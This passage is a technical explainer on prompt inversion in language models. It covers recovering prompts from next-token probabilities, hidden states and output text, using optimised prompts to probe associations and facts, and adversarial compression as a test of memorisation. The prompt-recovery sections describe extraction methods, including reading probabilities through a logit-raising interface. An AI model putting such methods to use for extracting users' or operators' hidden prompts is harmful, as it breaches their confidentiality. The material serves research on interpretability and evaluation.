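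Morris and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from a language model's next-token probabilities. Llama-2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each prediction is a list of 32,000 probabilities. They took the logarithm of each one, divided the list into 42 pieces, and converted each piece into a vector that the second model could process like a word. They trained the second model on 2.33 million instructions.

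On held-out instructions, the second model recovered 27% of prompts exactly, and its average token-level F1, a measure of overlap with the original, was 78 out of 100. A similar model given only Llama's written output, tested on the chat version, recovered none exactly. The second model did worse on prompts from other sources, recovering only about 10% of requests to write code exactly, so it relied partly on patterns common in instructions.

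Morris and colleagues' method doesn't need the model's weights, unlike a gradient search. It also doesn't need direct access to the probabilities if the company running the model lets users raise individual logits. The researchers raised one token's logit until that token became the top prediction, then used the size of the increase to calculate its original probability relative to the most likely token. Repeating this for every token reconstructs the full list of probabilities.

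### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

The vectors inside the model contain enough information to identify the prompt exactly. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same final vector at the last position. If r(s; θ) is that vector for prompt s in a model with weights θ, then with probability one

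s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

Nikolaou and colleagues' proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. The model's components are smooth enough that this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. They rule out the first possibility by constructing a choice of weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. Random starting weights have zero probability of falling in the measure-zero set, and they also show that gradient descent does not move the weights into it. Because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all of them together.

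Exceptions exist, but someone would have to build them deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared 100,000 real prompts, or about five billion pairs, in several models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers the prompt from the hidden states at every position of one layer:

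1. Try tokens in the first position until one produces the observed first state.
2. Keep that token and try tokens in the second position until one produces the second state.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

This works because each state depends only on the tokens up to its position. A 20-token GPT-2 prompt needs at most about a million trials, and SipIt uses gradients to try the most promising tokens first. In a test on 100 such prompts, it recovered every one exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. PEZ recovered none, but Wen and colleagues designed it to find any effective prompt, not the original. But SipIt needs much more information than a next-token prediction provides. In principle, the last state alone determines the prompt, though Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work.

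*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) uses a search that closely resembles prompt inversion in embedding space. For each position, the search adjusts a continuous vector until GPT-2 produces the observed hidden state, then tests nearby tokens. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and up to 10,000 candidates. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together.

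Projection works far better in prompt recovery than in prompt inversion because recovery has an optimum exactly at a real token's embedding, since the original token's embedding reproduces the observed state perfectly. In inversion, the vector that makes " dog" most probable generally lies between token embeddings.

The uniqueness result also affects how to interpret probes. Hewitt and Liang noted that if activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof indicates that the last state does preserve the whole input. A powerful probe's success may therefore show only that the answer depends on the input, which is one more reason to test whether the model uses the information the probe extracts.

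### Recovering a prompt from the output text

A third approach needs only the text a model writes. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a reverse model from scratch on text generated by the model under study. They had that model write a passage starting from each token in its vocabulary, then reversed the token order in each passage. They then fine-tuned the reverse model on 400 real prompts and responses and tested it on 100 others.

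For Qwen3-0.6B Chat, the reconstructed prompts had an exact-match score of 64.8 out of 100. This doesn't seem to be the percentage of prompts recovered in full. Each of those prompts should have a token-level F1 of 100, so the average F1 would be at least 64.8, but it was 63.6. For Llama-2 7B Chat, which uses a different vocabulary from the reverse model, the exact-match score was only 17.

Suhail and colleagues also ran Qwen on the reconstructed prompts and compared the new responses with the originals, which gave an exact-match score of 61.8. This second test is closer to prompt inversion. They define the solution as the set of all prompts whose responses are close enough to the observed one. A whole response still narrows that set much more than the single token " dog" would.

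### Why many prompts can share one likely token

A hidden state has only one possible prompt, while a likely next token has a huge number, because the hidden state contains more information than the token's probability. The last hidden state in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers, which the model uses to calculate 50,257 logits. The probability of " dog" is a single number computed from those logits, and many different states can give it the same value.

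Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, a and b, and the vocabulary contains three tokens. The logits are a for " dog", b for " cat" and −b for " car". Two prompts produce different states:

| Prompt | Hidden state | Probability of " dog" | Probability of " cat" | Probability of " car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Second | (3, −0.5) | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

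The hidden state identifies the prompt that produced it. So do the three probabilities together, which is why Morris and colleagues' method benefits from the unlikely tokens. But both prompts give " dog" a probability of 0.90, so that probability alone can't distinguish them, and prompt inversion would accept either.

GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts but only 50,257 possible top predictions. Some token must therefore be the top prediction for at least 2 × 10⁴² of those prompts, even if every prompt produces a different hidden state.

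## What the prompts can and cannot say about learned statistics

Many prompts can make the same token likely, so finding one is weak evidence about what a model has learned. Researchers have nevertheless drawn conclusions from optimised prompts about a model's associations and even its training text. Suppose a search for the target " girl" returns a prompt containing "pretty". The table lists five claims a researcher might then make, from weakest to strongest.

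| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model makes " girl" likely after this prompt | One run of the model on the prompt |
| "Pretty" is part of the cause | More runs with "pretty" removed or replaced |
| The model associates prettiness with girls | The same word or its synonyms in prompts from separate starts, with a larger effect on " girl" than on similar targets |
| The association affects predictions on ordinary text | Natural sentences with and without the word |
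| The training text contains the association | Counts in the training text |

The search shows only that the model makes " girl" likely after this particular sequence of tokens. Someone who types the same characters may get different tokens, because a string can often be split in several ways. A careful researcher therefore converts the prompt to text and back to tokens before running the model.

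Removing "pretty", as in the deletion experiments on other optimised prompts, shows whether the word matters in this prompt, but not whether the model generally connects prettiness with girls. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for facts. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can complete it in at least one context, but as known only if the model gets it right whatever the wording. An optimised prompt is a single context that works, so it can't show that a link holds across different wordings.

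The claim about training text also needs its own evidence, even if the model favours " girl" after "pretty" in ordinary sentences. The two words might rarely occur together there, and the model could have generalised from sentences about pretty daughters and pretty princesses.

### The " girl" prompts and the internet

Rumbelow and Watkins left their readers to "lament the state of the internet" behind the prompts for " girl", which was a claim about both the training text and the wider internet it came from.

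A striking word in such a prompt could have other explanations. It may be left over from the search's starting point, or have no effect on the prediction. It may raise the probability of " boy" just as much, in which case the model links it with children in general. Rumbelow and Watkins point out that they optimise for the target's probability and not for realistic inputs, so the prompts needn't resemble anything on the internet.

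The training text may also differ from the internet as a whole. OpenAI trained GPT-2, one of the models studied, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, so the text reflects what those users chose to share. Outsiders can't count how often a word occurs near " girl" in it, because OpenAI never released the collection. The remark is a reasonable hypothesis, but the prompts can't confirm it.

### Probabilities after text the model never saw

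Most optimised prompts never occurred in training, so a probability of 0.99 for " girl" after one of them does not mean that " girl" followed that text 99 times out of 100.

Write n(x, y) for the number of times token y follows context x in the training text. Training tries to minimise

−Σ_x Σ_y n(x, y) log p(y | x)

If the model could choose its predictions for each context separately, the best choice would be the observed frequency n(x, y)/n(x), where n(x) is the number of times x occurs. A context that never occurs adds nothing to the sum, so the model's prediction there doesn't affect the objective. The same weights handle every input, so the model still makes a prediction for that context, extrapolated from other texts.

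A simple predictor illustrates the danger. Its score s for " girl" starts at −4. Each "pretty" in the prompt adds 2, each "little" adds 1.5 and each "}{" adds 3, and the probability of " girl" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training on thousands of sentences set the values for "pretty" and "little". The code fragment "}{" never occurred in training, so its value is still the random number it started with.

| Input | Score | Probability of " girl" |
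|---|---|---|
| None of the listed tokens | −4 | 0.02 |
| One "pretty" | −2 | 0.12 |
| Four "pretty" and one "little" | 5.5 | 0.996 |
| Three "}{" | 5 | 0.993 |

If no training text repeated "pretty" like this, the 0.996 reflects a real association extrapolated far beyond the data, while the 0.993 is an accident. A researcher who saw only these two probabilities could not tell which was which. The rise from 0.02 to 0.12 for a single "pretty" is smaller but more useful, because the researcher can compare it with the training text.

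A model also has to extrapolate on ordinary writing, since almost every long sentence is new to it. An optimised prompt can require more extrapolation because it can consist mostly of token pairs that never occurred in training, whereas a new sentence about a school consists mostly of familiar phrases.

### How many tokens can a short prompt reach?

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) measured how often a short prompt can make a chosen token the model's top prediction. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens to put in front of each one. For prompts of one to three tokens, they built the prompt backwards from the passage, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. For longer prompts, they used GCG, the token-swapping search. The table shows how often they succeeded.

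| Target | Falcon-7B | Llama-7B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real next token | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A random token from the vocabulary | 46.4% | – | – |

For Falcon-7B, the search succeeded about twice as often with the real next token as with a random one. If a target is equally likely to be either, a successful search raises the probability that it is the real one from 50% to only about 68%. If a search can reach nearly any plausible token and almost half of all the others, reaching a particular token is little evidence that the model links that token with anything.

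These percentages are minimums, because a stronger search might have succeeded where GCG failed after 34 steps. The task was also harder than prompt inversion in one way, because the passage stayed fixed at the end of the input and the search could not change the last token, which usually has the most influence. But the search could use any token in the vocabulary, including the target itself, so some successes may be trivial.

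Some tokens may never be the most probable next token, whatever the prompt. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) describes a limit called the softmax bottleneck. A model computes tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter vector, so it can produce only some of the possible probability distributions. Each logit is typically the dot product of that vector with the token's output embedding. If one token's output embedding is exactly halfway between those of two others, its logit is always the average of theirs, so it can never be higher than both.

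A common noun such as " girl" is unlikely to have this problem. In almost any trained model, a good search would probably find a prompt that makes it the most probable next token, whatever the model had learned about girls, so success is weak evidence about the model's associations. The difficulty of the search is not much better evidence. Bhargava and colleagues found that the model's original probability for a target was a poor guide to how long the prompt had to be, and some of the least likely tokens needed four prompt tokens or fewer. Evidence about associations therefore has to come from the content of the prompts.

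### AutoPrompt and factual knowledge

AutoPrompt's experiments on facts are the best-known attempt to measure a model's knowledge with optimised prompts. Shin and colleagues used LAMA, a benchmark of 41 relations, such as place of birth, with up to 1,000 facts for each. Given the subject Dante, for example, the model has to fill in the blank for place of birth with Florence.

For each relation, they searched for five or seven tokens to put between the subject and the blank. The search used up to 1,000 facts about the same relation, none of them in the test. To keep the prompts from giving away answers, they excluded proper nouns and every answer in those facts. For the position an athlete plays, the search returned "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive".

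BERT's first choice was correct for 43.3% of facts with the seven-token prompts, compared with 31.1% with handwritten prompts and 34.1% with the best earlier set of single prompts, which other researchers had found by mining Wikipedia and paraphrasing. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested. They described prompting as a lower bound on knowledge, since a wrong answer may be due to a bad prompt.

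There is good evidence that a single prompt can miss some of what a model knows. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested many prompts per fact and found that models hold more knowledge than the best single template reveals. But the number of correct answers a prompt gets is a lower bound on the model's knowledge only if those answers come from the model, and an optimised prompt can supply some of them itself.

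### Controls with randomly initialised models

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, first checked how many answers someone could guess from the training facts alone. Always giving the most common answer for each relation was right 17.3% of the time. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name reached 24.6%. It could learn, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

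They then ran prompt searches on a BERT with random weights, using AutoPrompt and their own method, OptiPrompt, which searches for soft prompts. This model encodes no facts, so any success must come from the examples used in the search. The table shows accuracy on a subset of LAMA.

| Method | Trained BERT | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 50.8% | 19.9% |

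With the random model, OptiPrompt answered "Antarctica" to every continent question in the full benchmark and got 72.3% right, because that was the correct answer for most of the subjects.

AutoPrompt's score of zero doesn't show that it is free of the same fault. Zhong and colleagues think a fully random model is just harder to optimise prompts for. When they randomised only the input embeddings, AutoPrompt found prompts that gave some correct answers. With the ordinary trained BERT, AutoPrompt's prompts for six relations produced the most common answer for more than 95% of subjects.

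To estimate how much AutoPrompt benefits from regularities in its training facts, "Factual Probing Is [MASK]" classes a fact as easy if models fitted only to those training facts could predict it, and as hard otherwise. AutoPrompt improved on handwritten prompts by 26.7 percentage points on easy facts (68.2% against 41.5%) but by only 2.4 points on hard ones (26.7% against 24.3%). Much of its advantage may therefore come from those regularities. BERT may also have learned many of the easy facts in pretraining, so this division can't show where any single answer came from. OptiPrompt reached 33.0% on hard facts, which is better evidence that optimisation can also recover facts from BERT that other prompts miss.

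Shin and colleagues reported some evidence that BERT relies on what it learned in training. In a separate task, they gave BERT a sentence stating the fact along with the prompt, and its accuracy was 90.7%. When they replaced the true answer in each sentence with a false one, such as Yokohama with Yorkshire, and counted the false one as correct, accuracy fell to 56.4%. The real facts BERT learned in training could explain this drop, but the replacements were random, so they also broke regularities such as the link between Japanese names and Japanese cities.

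### Does the objection apply to a single target?

The specific error that Zhong and colleagues found can't occur in prompt inversion for a single token, because nobody uses the prompt found for " girl" to answer new questions, so there is no test score to inflate.

The researcher also supplies the entire answer, which is a more basic and worse problem. Picking one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes about 15.6 bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. A ten-token prompt can carry about 156 bits, so the search has ample room to encode the target in the prompt in some form, and the model's prediction of " girl" is therefore not a discovery about the model.

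A researcher can still learn something from one of AutoPrompt's failures. For the relation "position held", it found a prompt that contains "explorers voting municipal" and ends in "consecrated". BERT then answered "bishop" for every subject in the test. This is useless as a measure of knowledge about people, since only 27.3% of the subjects were bishops. But the search had in effect solved the inversion problem for "bishop", and "consecrated" is a sensible clue to an association that BERT learned from ordinary English. The researchers had supplied "bishop" as the most common answer, but the word "consecrated" came from the search.

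A clue of this kind still needs testing, because small words can also have large effects. Zhong and colleagues found that changing a handwritten prompt from "has the position of" to "has the position of a" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%. The added "a" mainly indicates that a countable noun is coming, so the increase isn't evidence that BERT associates "a" with bishops.

The control with random weights also applies here, but for a single target the important comparison is between the words in the trained model's prompts and those in the untrained model's prompts. Words that recur in both probably come from the search method or the vocabulary.

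### Memorisation as compression

A longer target allows a stronger argument about training text, provided that the prompt hasn't supplied the text itself, as an optimised input vector can. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) found that one such vector could make Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights frozen, reproduce a text of up to 1,568 tokens, or nearly 800 tokens of random words. The random sequences aren't in the training text, so most of the information about them must be in the vector. *Memory Tokens* (2025) reports similar reconstructions with models including GPT-2.

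Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, therefore made the length of the prompt the test. They accept that optimised prompts can produce text a model has never seen. But they count a training text y as memorised if a prompt with fewer tokens than y makes the model produce it exactly under greedy decoding. Their measure is the adversarial compression ratio:

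ACR = (number of tokens in y) / (number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces y)

A ratio above 1 counts as memorisation. The search for the shortest prompt starts by running GCG from five random tokens. After a success, it runs again with one token fewer, and after a failure, with five more. This may not find the shortest possible prompt, so the true ratio can be higher than the reported one.

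In tests on the Pythia models, the method compressed none of 100 random token strings and no sentences from news articles published after the models were trained. On Pythia-1.4B, it compressed some sentences from Wikipedia and almost half of a set of famous quotations. It compressed more of the quotations on larger Pythia models. The method also revealed text that a model does not normally produce. After other researchers had trained a Llama 2 model to forget Harry Potter, the method could still compress nearly as much of the Harry Potter text as before.

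The check on random strings is weak evidence for the method. A vocabulary of V tokens gives V^m strings of m tokens but only about V^(m−1) shorter prompts, and each prompt has just one greedy output. At most about one random string in V can therefore have a ratio above 1. Pythia's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, so all 100 strings were practically certain to pass, whether or not the method can detect memorisation.

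Natural sentences are a harder test, because a language model already predicts much of any sentence. At a perplexity of 40, which is typical of short passages from Pythia's training data, each token takes about 5.3 bits to specify. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each prompt token can carry about 15 bits. In principle, nine prompt tokens could carry enough information to specify a new 23-token sentence. GCG probably falls far short of this limit, which may be why the news sentences passed. Even so, a ratio slightly above 1 is weak evidence of memorisation.

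Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) produced a counterexample in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using Llama 2 13B and two quotations from athletes. One was hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing every shot you don't take. The other was a remark basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

| Quotation | Tokens in quotation | Tokens in prompt | ACR |
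|---|---|---|---|
| Gretzky | 17 | 14 | 1.21 |
| Brunson | 23 | 22 | 1.05 |

Both count as memorised by this measure, although the model can't have memorised Brunson's remark. The prompt for it contained many of the remark's words, including "allowed", "worst", "think" and "scenario". Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for each word it shares with the target. Even a penalty of one token per shared word would bring Brunson's ratio down to 1 or below.

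They also used a looser definition of success than the original. In 11 of 16 runs, the published program had reported success for prompts that failed to produce the target under greedy decoding, so they required only a geometric mean probability of 0.9 per token. For a 23-token remark, this guarantees a probability of only about 9% for the whole remark. The example shows that the criterion needs matched controls, but not how often the original version would be wrong.

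Single-token targets are outside the method's scope altogether. A prompt needs at least one token, so the ratio for " girl" can't exceed 1.

### A study of " girl" and " boy"

To correct for this, Cooper and colleagues run the same procedure on comparable text that the model can't have memorised. In one test, they prompted OLMo 2 32B with 50 tokens of a Wikipedia passage and checked whether it produced the next ten exactly. It did so for about 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of passages from entries written later. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be ordinary prediction. A sound study of " girl" would likewise use comparable targets as a baseline.

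The model should have public weights and public training text, like Pythia or OLMo 2. The targets could be " girl", " boy" and 38 other single-token nouns that are about as common, such as " teacher" and " farmer". Every search would start from random tokens and use the same prompt length and number of steps. No prompt could contain the letters "girl" or "boy", or its own target word.

With 80 random starts per target, the study would need 3,200 searches. EPO takes 200 seconds per search on Pythia-12B, so this would take about a week on one graphics card. The researcher could look for recurring words in half the runs for each target, then form a hypothesis to test on the other half. For example, they might notice in the first half that prompts for " girl" contain many words about appearance. Testing this on the same runs would be circular, because almost any set of prompts has some pattern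 that looks meaningful. People who don't know the targets should decide which words are about appearance.

Cooper and colleagues' formula for comparing a score with N controls also works here:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

Suppose 14 of the 40 test runs for " girl" contain a word about appearance, and only one of the 39 other nouns reaches 14 or more. Counting " girl" itself, 2 of the 40 nouns reach that count, so p = 2/40, or 0.05. If " girl" were no different from the other nouns, a result this extreme would occur at most 5% of the time. This calculation is only as reliable as the match between the nouns. " Boy" is the closest match, but one control can't show how much the count normally varies between nouns.

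The researcher would run the same searches on several copies of the model with random weights. If words about appearance are just as common in the resulting prompts, those words reflect the search or the vocabulary. AutoPrompt failed on the BERT with random weights, so these searches may barely raise the target's probability, but the words they select are still a useful baseline.

Token removal should measure the effect on both " girl" and " boy". Suppose that deleting "pretty" from a prompt lowers the probability of " girl" from 0.60 to 0.30 and that of " boy" from 0.06 to 0.03. Because " girl" is ten times as likely as " boy" both before and after the deletion, "pretty" raises both probabilities in this prompt without favouring " girl". Words such as "daughter" and "princess" need separate treatment because they refer to girls or women by definition, so their effect is not evidence of a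 stereotype.

The researcher would next write natural sentences using the recurring words. After "The teacher smiled at the pretty", the model might give " girl" a probability of 0.10 and " boy" 0.01. With "quiet" in place of "pretty", the probabilities might be 0.06 and 0.03. The ratio of " girl" to " boy" is then 10 with "pretty" and 2 with "quiet", a fivefold difference. The researcher would repeat this with dozens of sentences and several neutral words, since any one sentence may be unusual.

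Researchers can then compute the same ratio from the training text. If "pretty girl" occurs 8,000 times and "pretty boy" 2,000 times, while "quiet girl" and "quiet boy" occur 500 times each, "pretty" multiplies the ratio by four. That is close to the model's factor of five, so the training text could account for most of the effect. Researchers should also count cases where the two words are a few positions apart. They should read a sample of the passages too, because some cases of "pretty boy" will refer to the gangster Pretty Boy Floyd, and some passages about pretty girls will be complaints about the stereotype.

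Different recurring words could lead to different conclusions, as in these invented results:

| Word in the " girl" prompts | In natural sentences | In the training text | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pretty" | Favours " girl" | More common near " girl" | The model learned an association that the text contains |
| "ballet" | Favours " girl" | Rare near either word | The model generalised from related text, or the count missed indirect links |
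| "blond" | No difference | No difference | The word works only in unusual prompts |
| "}{" | Has no natural use | Absent | The model responds accidentally to strange input |

If no word recurs, the result is inconclusive. The search looks for the strongest triggers, so a moderate association with "pretty" may never appear, even if it affects thousands of ordinary predictions. The sentence tests and counts don't depend on the search, so the researcher could still run them on words chosen in advance.

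Matching counts would show that the training text contains the association, but not that the model learned it from the passages counted. A researcher could test this by training two small models, one on the original text and one on a copy that swaps "girl" and "boy" wherever "pretty" is nearby. If the second model's preference after "pretty" is reversed, those passages caused it. Retraining a large model this way would be very expensive, so the counts will usually be the only evidence for large models.
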